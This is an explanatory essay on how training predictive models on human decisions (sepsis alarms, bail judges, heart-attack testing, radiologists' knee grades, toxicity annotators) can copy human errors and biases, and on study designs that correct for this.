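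In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the alarm against a different definition of sepsis. Their definition combined surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with diagnostic codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ damage. Across 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 7% of which involved sepsis, they found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

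At the score Michigan used to trigger an alarm, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and clinicians had already given many of those with sepsis timely antibiotics. The alarm flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 hospitalizations it flagged. Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagree about how to define sepsis and its onset.

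### Before anyone suspects sepsis

The score of 0.63 doesn't show whether the alarm came before or after clinicians suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted predictions made before patients met the definition of sepsis, but clinicians often act before then. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used four orders as signs that a clinician suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which looks for bacteria in the blood) and a test for lactate (which builds up when organs are short of oxygen). They studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of the four orders came before the patient met the definition.

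They then scored the same model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of the four orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as a patient picked at random, since 4.9% of all the hospitalizations involved sepsis.

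The AUROC fell most, to 0.53, when predictions were cut off just before the first blood culture order. It was almost unchanged, at 0.61, when they were cut off before the first order for fluids. This fits the idea that the model depends on clinicians' suspicions, because doctors often order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

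### How much of the drop comes from having less data

A more innocent explanation for some of the drop is that the record contains less information early in a stay, which would make prediction harder for any model. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders for tests or drugs on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the sepsis criteria.

To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic details and information from past visits, but no orders. Before patients met the sepsis criteria, its AUROC was 0.60, nearly the same as the Epic model's 0.62. Before any sign of treatment, the comparison model's AUROC was 0.51.

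The comparison model, which used no orders, thus lost 0.09, and the Epic model lost 0.15. This suggests that more than half of the Epic model's drop came from having to predict earlier with less data, and that the remaining 0.06 came from its dependence on what clinicians had done. The estimate is rough because the two models differ in other ways and because the comparison model's data may also reflect clinicians' suspicions. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which patients whose nurses recorded their vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest, so even routine measurements can indicate that a nurse is worried.

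Kamran and colleagues also sorted the sepsis patients into five groups by how many orders they had when treatment began. In every group, the Epic model did worse on predictions made before treatment than on predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, although the difference was smaller in groups with more orders. Having less data before treatment therefore can't explain the whole drop.

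Part of the AUROC of 0.87 probably comes from the scoring method. The study gave each hospitalization the highest score the model reached before the cut-off, which makes sense because an alarm sounds the first time the score passes a threshold. But a longer stay gives the score more chances to be high, and patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 for the others. If an alarm drew a new random number at every update, a patient with 268 hours of draws would have a higher maximum than one with 86 hours in 268 / (268 + 86) = 76% of cases, which is an AUROC of 0.76 without any medical information. Real scores change slowly, so the actual effect must be much smaller.

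The earlier cut-offs bias the results in the opposite direction. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours, while patients who never had sepsis or any of the four orders continued to be scored until discharge. This may be why the last AUROC, 0.47, was slightly below the 0.5 expected of a useless model. The bias means that 0.47 somewhat understates the Epic model's performance, but the comparison with the order-free model is less affected because both models faced the same disadvantage.

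### Epic's reply and the evidence from hospital wards

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and found benefits. The spokesperson cited 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in the amount used.

The 44% matches the figure in a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alarm. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that study very open to bias. The study used billing codes to identify sepsis patients, and a hospital campaigning against sepsis may start to diagnose milder cases. The death rate among diagnosed patients would then fall even if the alarm did nothing.

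A randomised trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, is stronger evidence for the alarm. ContagionLive reports that it covered 598 emergency patients in 2019. Staff saw the alarms for 285 of them, while the system recorded the alarms for the other 313 without showing them to staff. Barey says that emergency patients got antibiotics almost an hour faster and had shorter stays, and that the hospital ended the trial early and turned the alarms on for everyone. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study at another institution that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

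An alarm could speed up treatment even if it mostly repeated what a clinician already suspected. At MetroHealth, the alarm went to doctors and pharmacists who had an agreed way of responding. If a nurse's concern led to a lactate test, and the test raised the score, the alarm could bring a pharmacist into the case sooner than the nurse would have. The trial measured the effect of the alarm and the team's response together, so its result is compatible with Kamran and colleagues' finding. The AUROC before treatment is therefore a poor guide to whether a hospital will benefit, though it is a better guide to whether the model can find patients whom nobody is worried about.

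### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that Epic also changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* covered a review that found an average AUROC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies in the review had tested its first-generation models. That is a fair point, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original model, while 95 were using the new one.

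Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report those figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. Across the systems, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. They then repeated Kamran and colleagues' test by moving the cut-off forward to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The new version's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Michigan, where the original had looked no better than guessing, it was 0.80. When the new alarm was right, it typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first of these orders.

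The alarm was live during this study, so it could have affected which patients counted as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis only if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection, which researchers identify by orders for a culture and antibiotics. An alarm can prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient may then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals switched models, and the original alarm was already running before the switch.

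Dutta and colleagues avoided the loop by hiding the scores from clinicians. They trained the new version on about 250,000 visits to Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area and beyond, and tested it on another 198,494 in 2024. The AUROC was 0.89 for the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 for the definition the US government uses for hospital quality reports, and 0.85 for one used for public health surveillance.

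They also tested predictions made before treatment and concluded that the model showed no significant loss in performance. This is limited reassurance for Sepsis-3, because Dutta and colleagues dated its onset to the first culture or antibiotics, so cutting off predictions at the first order for either removes very little. The definition used for quality reports provides a better test because its onset depends on signs of inflammation and organ damage. Under that definition, the AUROC fell slightly.

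Cutting off predictions before the first lactate order gave a different result. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75, but a measure of how many flagged patients really have sepsis improved. That would be odd if the model had only lost information. Perhaps the cut-off also changed which patients were compared, leaving a group in which sepsis was more common and harder to tell apart from other serious illness.

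Together, the two studies are good evidence that the new version can identify many patients before clinicians act, which the original could not do at Michigan. The new version still uses medications and procedures as inputs, so Epic did not achieve this by removing all the data that reflect clinicians' behaviour. Neither study shows which of the changes caused the improvement.

The headline figures exaggerate the improvement because the studies included different patients. Kamran and colleagues included only people admitted to hospital. In Dutta and colleagues' data, 68% were emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Almost none of them had sepsis, so they were easy to rank as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the new version's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

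False alarms remain common. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the new version caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged 21% of all visits. Staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. Neither study measured whether the new version saves lives.

The label still has the gap that Singh described in the original. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, their definition includes only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If a patient had sepsis that nobody treated, a correct alarm would count as a false one. Changing the cut-off time can't fix this. Doctors would have to review the charts of untreated patients, just as an audit by people who know the slang could correct the moderators' labels.

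### Models of whole medical histories

Some newer models predict a person's future diagnoses across many diseases instead of just one. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, adapted GPT-2 to do this. GPT-2 is an early language model, which predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Their model, Delphi-2M, uses a person's past diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking to predict which of more than 1,000 diseases will be diagnosed next, and when. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research project, and also tested it on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark.

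Delphi-2M's AUROC for the next diagnosis averaged about 0.76, after accounting for age and sex, on UK Biobank participants it had not trained on. For diagnoses ten years ahead, it was 0.70. For cardiovascular disease and dementia, Delphi-2M did about as well as the risk scores doctors already use.

Each event in such a history records something a clinician did. As Agniel and colleagues note, the date on a diabetes code is the day of the diagnosis, and the disease may have begun years earlier. A vague diagnosis is often followed by a more precise one when further test results come back. Shmatko and colleagues recognise that many of the next events in their data occur within weeks or months, through this process or an acute illness. In these cases the model is partly predicting the next step of an investigation already under way. The ten-year figure is harder to explain this way, so it is better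 evidence that the model has learned something about disease.

Shmatko and colleagues also found biases that the model had learned from its training data, including one from the source of a record. UK Biobank combines information from hospitals, family doctors and the participants themselves, and these sources tend to record different things. Doctors usually diagnose blood poisoning in a hospital, for example. A model can therefore learn to expect blood poisoning in people with other diagnoses that mostly come from hospital records, even when the diseases have no biological connection. For someone with few hospital records, a low prediction might reflect good health or just missing records.

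A direct measurement can avoid some of these problems. A single blood marker, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did from the person's whole diagnostic history. This supports Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' advice to look to data about the patient's body for improvements.

Some users, though, like the insurer in the pneumonia example, need to predict disease and clinicians' behaviour together. A health service planning hospital capacity needs to know how many people doctors will admit, including those who could have stayed at home. *Behind the paper* similarly recommends data on clinicians' actions for planning logistics and choosing groups of patients to study.

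Delphi-2M also seems better suited to this kind of planning than to advising individuals. Shmatko and colleagues gave the model the histories of more than 63,000 people up to age 60 and simulated one possible future for each. In the first year, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12–13% for predictions based only on age and sex. After 20 years, the figure had fallen below 14%. But across all the simulated futures, the rates of disease at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones, because errors about individuals largely cancelled out.

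They cancel out only while clinicians keep working the same way. Agniel and colleagues cite a case in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased new diagnoses. A model trained on records from before the incentives would have predicted too few diagnoses and appointments, even if depression had become no more common.

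## Bail, heart attack tests and knee X-rays: predicting outcomes instead of decisions

One way to avoid copying a decision-maker's mistakes is to train the model on something other than the decisions, such as what happened afterwards or what the person concerned reported. Three studies did this for decisions made by judges, emergency doctors and radiologists. The new labels revealed mistakes that a model trained on the decisions would have repeated, but they also had gaps, often because someone's decision had determined which outcomes were recorded.

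### Bail in New York City

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In New York City, judges base this decision on a prediction of whether the defendant would fail to appear in court if released (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024). In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied 758,027 of these decisions from 2008 to 2013. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date.

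Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict missed court dates from defendants' current charges, criminal records and ages, leaving out race and sex. The model was a set of gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees added one at a time, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released defendants missed court.

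A judge's unfounded suspicion can't change this label, which records what the defendant did. But the label exists only for defendants whom a judge released. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. Sixty have relatives in the courtroom, and 10% of these would miss court if released. The other 40 came alone, and half of them would miss court. A judge who notices the relatives releases the 60 and jails the 40. In the records, 10% of the released defendants miss court, so a model gives all 100 a risk of 10%, when the true average is 26%. It would recommend releasing the 40 as well, and 20 of them would miss court. As with the pneumonia model, testing on held-back records wouldn't reveal the mistake.

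### Using lenient judges to fill the gap

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using the fact that some judges release many more people than others. Judges who work the same shifts at the same courthouse see similar defendants, because the court's rota, not the facts of the case, determines who hears it. This makes it possible to compare a model with strict judges without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done. Lakkaraju and colleagues named the method "contraction" in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It works as follows:

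1. Sort the judges into five groups by how often they release defendants.
2. Take the defendants released by the most lenient group. The outcome is known for all of them.
3. Have the model "jail" some of these defendants, starting with the riskiest, until its release rate matches that of a stricter group.
4. Compare how many of the remaining defendants missed court with how many did under the stricter judges.

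The second most lenient group of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group did, and had 9.9% fewer missed court appearances. The model could have reduced missed appearances by 20.1% by jailing the same number of extra people, or matched the judges' 9.9% by jailing only 2.8 points more. The most lenient judges released a little over 80% of defendants, so picking the extra 6.6 points at random would have prevented about 8% of missed appearances, only slightly less than the 9.9% the stricter judges achieved.

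The comparison assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at noticing things that aren't in the file. If they were better, the model would get credit for their skill, because it starts from the people they chose to release. Contraction can show what happens when a model jails more people than the lenient judges did, but not what happens when it releases people whom every judge would have jailed.

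To estimate what would happen if the model made all the decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved from released defendants with similar files. In that simulation, the model reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7%, from about 11.3% of all defendants to 8.5%, without jailing more people. It could instead jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear, which would reduce the share of defendants in jail from about 26% to 15%. These estimates are less certain than the contraction results, because they would overstate the reductions if judges had good reasons, not recorded in the files, for jailing the people they did.

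Judges may also have aims that the label ignores. For example, a judge may jail a defendant who is likely to turn up in court because the judge is worried about violence. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes and found that every category of crime, including violent crime, fell under the model's decisions. When they required the model to jail no larger a share of Black and Hispanic defendants than the judges did, missed appearances still fell by about 23%.

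### The model of the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model on the same files to predict whether the judge would release the defendant. This was judgmental bootstrapping with a more flexible formula than the psychologists had used. At the same release rate, choosing whom to release by this model's predictions led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' own decisions, and the model trained on missed court dates did better still.

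Goldberg found the same pattern with psychologists, but the bail result is more surprising because judges see much that the file leaves out, including the defendant's manner and the lawyers' arguments. A model trained to copy their decisions did better than they did without this information, so the judges gained less from it than they lost by being inconsistent and reacting to things that didn't matter.

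One of those things may be the defendant's face. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), a later paper by two of the same economists, reports that a model given only the mug shot could account for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions about whom to jail. A developer who trained a model on those decisions and the photographs would get one that matched judges' decisions more often and recommended jail partly because of how people looked.

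Another way to look for mistakes is to check whether any reasonable trade-off between jail and missed court dates could explain a judge's decisions. One judge may mind missed court dates more than another, and both can be right about the risks. But if a judge jails low-risk defendants and releases similar defendants at higher risk, no single trade-off can explain it. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes a study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that applied this test to 758,027 New York decisions. At least 32% of judges made decisions that were inconsistent in this way, although the article also gives a lower figure of at least 20%. Rambachan found that replacing these judges with a model only in the kinds of case where they make systematic mistakes was better than leaving things as they were. It was less clear whether replacing them entirely would be better,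 since judges may have useful private information about the remaining cases.

### When the outcome is somebody else's decision

Many risk tools for courts predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. An arrest is a police officer's decision, so a model trained on arrests may learn to predict what police decide instead of what judges decide. Suppose 20% of defendants in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but police catch half of the reoffenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The recorded re-arrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A model that predicts re-arrest perfectly will rate defendants in the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous on average.

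In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023), Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues tried to measure this effect. They estimated how many offences by different groups go unrecorded, then added simulated offences to real arrest records to match those estimates. On four risk tools in current use, Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people with similar arrest records, and 4.5 to 11.0 points higher than white people with similar estimated offending. The larger figures depend on the estimates of unrecorded crime, which nobody can check case by case.

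This objection applies less to the bail study than to most, because its main outcome is whether a defendant turned up for a hearing, which comes from the court and doesn't depend on where police patrol. But the model still uses the defendant's earlier arrests as inputs. If police arrest Black people on weaker grounds, an earlier arrest is weaker evidence about a Black defendant than about a white one, and a model that isn't given race has to give both arrests the same weight.

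Ludwig and Mullainathan, two of the economists behind the bail study, blame the failures of algorithms in criminal justice on how people build them, while critics blame noisy and biased data. They also point out that the alternative to algorithms is a system "inconsistent in its judgments, mistaken in its predictions, and disparate in its impacts". Judges read the same arrest records, and nobody can retrain them on a better label. This is a good argument for choosing the outcome carefully, as the bail study did, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to predict crime itself, because no algorithm can recover offences that nobody recorded.

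Even missed court dates depend partly on what the authorities do. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), Fishbane, Ouss and Shah redesigned the summons form that New York police give people for minor offences and texted reminders to some of them. These changes reduced failures to appear by 13% to 21%. Some people who would have counted as a flight risk had evidently forgotten the date or misread the form. A model trained on the old outcomes predicts who will miss court without a reminder, so its prediction is a poor reason to jail someone who would have come if reminded.

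The same problem affected a well-known algorithm that hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra help. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Costs are recorded facts, but they reflect whether a patient could get to a doctor and what the doctor then ordered. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), cited in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, found that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

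### Testing for heart attacks

An emergency doctor who suspects a blocked heart artery can order a stress test or a catheterization, in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries. If the test finds a blockage, doctors can open it with a stent or route blood around it with bypass surgery. The tests are expensive and carry some risk, so doctors have to judge who needs one.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied about 246,000 emergency visits to a large American hospital, around 3% of which led to a heart attack test. They trained a model on the tested patients to predict whether the test would lead to a stent or bypass. Because the model learned which tests turned out to be worthwhile, rather than whom doctors chose to test, it could predict that a test would be worthwhile for a patient the doctors hadn't tested, or not worthwhile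 for one they had.

Over-testing is easier to establish than under-testing, because every tested patient has a result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer took tested patients the model had not trained on and sorted them by predicted risk. Overall, about 15% of the tests led to treatment, and testing cost around $90,000 for each year of life gained, which many health economists would consider acceptable. But in the group the model rated lowest-risk, tests rarely found anything to treat, and the cost was more than $1 million for each year of life gained.

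Selective labels also make under-testing hard to measure. The model rated many untested patients as high-risk, but nobody knows what their tests would have shown. The doctor may have seen something reassuring that the record leaves out, in which case the model's rating is wrong and the decision not to test was right. Some patients are also too frail for surgery, so a test would not change their care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded patients for whom this seemed likely, including the very old and those with other serious illnesses.

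They then looked at the high-risk patients whom doctors had sent away without a test. In the weeks after the visit, these patients had heart attacks and other serious heart problems, and died, at rates high enough that clinical guidelines would have called for a test. If the doctors had been relying on accurate private information, these patients should have done well. Heart attacks appear in the records only if somebody diagnoses them, so this measure again depends partly on doctors, but counting deaths avoids that problem.

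But a bad outcome doesn't prove that a test would have prevented it. To find out whether testing helped, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts, much as the bail study compared judges. Some emergency teams test more readily than others, and patients don't choose which team is on duty, so similar patients have different chances of being tested for reasons unrelated to their health. Across all patients, arriving during a shift that tested more made little difference to survival. Among patients the model rated as high-risk, it was associated with a significantly lower death rate over the following year.

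The extra tests helped some patients and did nothing for most, so the average result alone would have made them look like a waste. The shift comparison could still mislead if teams that test more are also better in other ways, such as prescribing heart drugs sooner. But to explain the result, those advantages would have to help mainly the patients the model rated as high-risk.

Income from tests or fear of lawsuits could explain why doctors test too many people, but not why doctors at the same hospital also overlook patients at high risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that doctors misjudge the risk itself. By fitting models to the doctors' decisions, they found that doctors seem to use too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. If doctors ranked patients correctly, a hospital could tell them to order fewer tests and lose only the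 least useful ones, but when the ranking is wrong, the same instruction also cuts tests for patients who need them.

The new label also depends on a human decision. A cardiologist decides who gets a stent, and cardiologists disagree about which blockages need one. If they put stents in some patients who would have been fine without them, the model will count those patients' tests as successes. The deaths in the shift comparison are useful here as well, because they don't depend on a cardiologist's view of the test.

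### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease that wears away the joint, report more pain on average than white patients, even when radiologists have graded their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may miss damage that hurts. Radiologists usually use the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and was developed in the 1950s on white British patients.

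Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee. They measured pain with a score from a standard questionnaire. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the data came from a long-running study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 2,877 of these people and tested it on another 1,295. They also trained it to predict 19 features that radiologists had recorded, such as narrowing of the joint.

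Pierson and colleagues measured how much of the racial gap in pain a severity score explains by comparing the average gap between Black patients and the others with the gap that remains among patients with the same score. If the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, the score explains 40% of it. The radiologists' grade explained 9% of the gap and the network's score explained 43%, or 4.7 times as much. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

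The network's score explained about 16% of the variation in pain between individuals and the grade about 10%, so most of the variation remained unexplained. If judged by agreement with radiologists, the network would have looked worse than a faithful copy of them, even though it was better at finding knees that hurt. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats the study as a new kind of project because Pierson and colleagues built the algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity, whereas earlier work had mostly looked for unfairness in existing tools.

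### Is a pain report any better than a grade?

A pain score is also a person's judgment. Two people with the same knee damage may give different scores because one of them slept badly or reads the scale differently. But for training a model of pain, the patient's score is far better than the radiologist's, because the patient feels the pain while the radiologist infers it from an image, and no instrument can show that the patient's answer is wrong.

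The choice of input also limits how much harm a biased report can do. Suppose stress at work leads one group of patients to report more pain than the condition of their knees would suggest. A network given only knee X-rays can predict pain only from what is visible in them. The stress isn't visible, so the network should treat the extra pain as random error and average it out.

But race may also be visible in the X-rays. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can identify a patient's race from X-rays, even though doctors can't. A network could therefore learn to recognise Black patients and predict more pain for all of them. Its score would seem to explain much of the racial gap in pain without measuring anything about their knees, and its predictions would again include the effects of stress.

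A network that only detected race couldn't tell which of two Black patients was in more pain. Pierson and colleagues' score did predict pain within racial groups, so it can't have been only a disguised measure of race, though some of the 43% could still come from detecting race. Pierson and colleagues found that the score's advantage depended on training on a diverse set of patients. This fits their explanation that the network needs examples of kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients. It also fits the possibility that the network partly detects race, because a network trained without Black patients can't learn to associate them with pain.

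Doctors use severity grades to help decide who should get a knee replacement, so a better score could give more Black patients access to surgery. But pain before surgery isn't quite the right target for that decision, because a surgeon needs to know how much the operation would relieve the pain. The records can show this only for patients who had the operation, so it is missing for those whom the old grade kept out of surgery.

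### Estimating risk when outcomes are missing

The three studies had either differences between decision-makers or an outcome for everyone, but researchers have also looked for methods that need less information. In *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) considered medical tests, where only tested patients have a result. The data alone fit a wide range of risks for untested patients, so they added facts from outside the data.

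One such fact is how common the disease is overall. Suppose doctors test 10% of women for a cancer and 5% of those tests are positive, so 0.5% of all women test positive. If a national survey has found that 1% of women have the cancer, the other 0.5% must be among the untested 90%, whose average risk is therefore 0.5% / 0.9, or about 0.56%. The survey figure rules out a model that gives every untested woman the same 5% risk as the tested women, though it can't be used to identify which untested women are ill.

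Their second constraint assumes that doctors test according to risk, except where a few named features, such as the age limits of a screening programme, lead them to do otherwise. This helps because the decision to test then carries information about risk that the record doesn't contain. But the assumption is strong, and it would be wrong for the emergency doctors who gave too much weight to chest pain, unless the researchers knew to list chest pain among the exceptions.

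For bail, researchers can use differences between judges to estimate how many defendants would miss court if judges released everyone, which no survey could measure. Suppose 12% of released defendants miss court under judges who release 60% of them, and 15% under judges who release 80%. If the trend continues in a straight line, the rate would be 18% with everyone released. The 20% whom the more lenient judges jailed would then have missed court 30% of the time, since 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30% = 18%. This estimate assumes the trend is a straight line, and it is more believable when some judges already release almost everyone.

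Another option is to train a model on a few reliable outcomes and many unreliable ones. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) does this for city problems such as potholes and rats. New York's inspectors rate conditions reliably but visit only some places, while residents' complaints cover the whole city but depend on who chooses to complain. The researchers trained one model on about 1 million inspection ratings and 9.6 million complaints. It predicted the true conditions better than models trained on either source alone, especially where inspections were scarce. They also used it to measure the bias in the complaints, and found that residents of richer neighbourhoods report problems at higher rates. If the city had assigned repair crews using a model trained only on complaints, it would have sent them to those neighbourhoods too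 often.

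## Content moderation calls and toxicity labels

In the cases so far, there was a fact independent of anyone's judgment, such as whether a defendant would have come to court or whether a knee hurt, even when nobody had recorded it. The example of moderators who misread a slang word relied on the same assumption, that each post either broke the rule or didn't, whatever the moderators thought. But whether a comment is toxic depends partly on how people react to it, and people react to the same comment differently. If there is no fact beyond their reactions, a model that copies those reactions can't be wrong about toxicity, though it may be copying the reactions of the wrong people.

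### Labels on African American English

To train a toxicity filter, companies and researchers usually pay annotators to label items, typically without telling them who wrote each one. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of labeled tweets. Annotators had marked about 25,000 tweets in the first as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. A separate program estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many but not all Black Americans and by some other people. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

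In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" is an ordinary way of saying "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's parent company, was trained on annotators' labels. It gave the first sentence a score of 95% and the second 6%.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in the English typical of white users. These errors are measured against the annotators' own labels, so they add to any bias in those labels. Yet the classifier's overall accuracy was higher on AAE tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%. The 46.3% and 94.3% figures can both be right only if annotators had labelled at least 88% of the AAE test tweets offensive. With that share, a classifier can flag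 nearly every AAE tweet and still make few errors, just as the model in the slang example flagged every post with the word.

On a much larger set of tweets, the same classifier gave those in AAE an average 38.7% chance of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for those in white-aligned English. The gap was smaller between users who reported being African American (20.0%) and those who reported being white (13.5%). Reading these gaps as bias requires assuming that tweets in one dialect are no more toxic on average than tweets in the other, an assumption Sap and colleagues state.

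Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five collections. The labels may not be the only cause. The researchers who built the smaller collection found tweets by searching for terms from a hate-speech dictionary, which would bring in many AAE tweets that use reclaimed slurs. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a model could learn a false link between dialect and abuse even from perfect labels.

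### Telling annotators about the dialect

To find out how much of the problem lay in the labelling, Sap and colleagues had new annotators rate 1,351 tweets under three versions of the task, with five ratings per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its probable dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Everyone answered two questions, and the table gives the share who said yes for AAE tweets.

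| Information given | Offensive to you | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race of the author | 18.0% | 30.1% |

The change in the first column for dialect could be chance, but the other three changes are too large for that. The text of the tweets was the same throughout, so annotators apparently gave some of the original labels because they didn't know how to read the tweets. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators, three-quarters of whom were white, may instead have avoided calling tweets offensive because they didn't want to seem prejudiced.

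Even when told the author's likely race, 30.1% of annotators thought the tweets could offend someone. Some of the remaining differences seem to come from annotators' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared toxicity ratings with answers to questions about politics, free speech and race. According to a later review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. For anti-Black language, Perspective's scores were closer to these annotators' ratings than to those of others.

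### Models that recognise the annotator

If labels depend on who gave them, a model can become more accurate by identifying the annotator. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested for this in three datasets of language questions. Annotators wrote the questions and supplied the answers, and a few people wrote most of the questions. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

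When Geva and colleagues added the writer's identity to each example, a model's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The 1.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA could have been chance. A model could also often identify the most productive writers from the text alone, so it might use their identities even when they aren't supplied.

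Geva and colleagues then tested models on questions from people who had written none of the training examples. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for all five groups of new writers was lower than on a random selection of questions, by as much as 23 points. Results on CommonsenseQA and MNLI were mixed. To check whether the new writers' questions were simply harder, they moved 10% to 30% of one writer's questions into the training data and tested on the rest. Accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which wouldn't happen if the questions were just difficult. On MNLI, which had far more examples and writers, accuracy barely changed.

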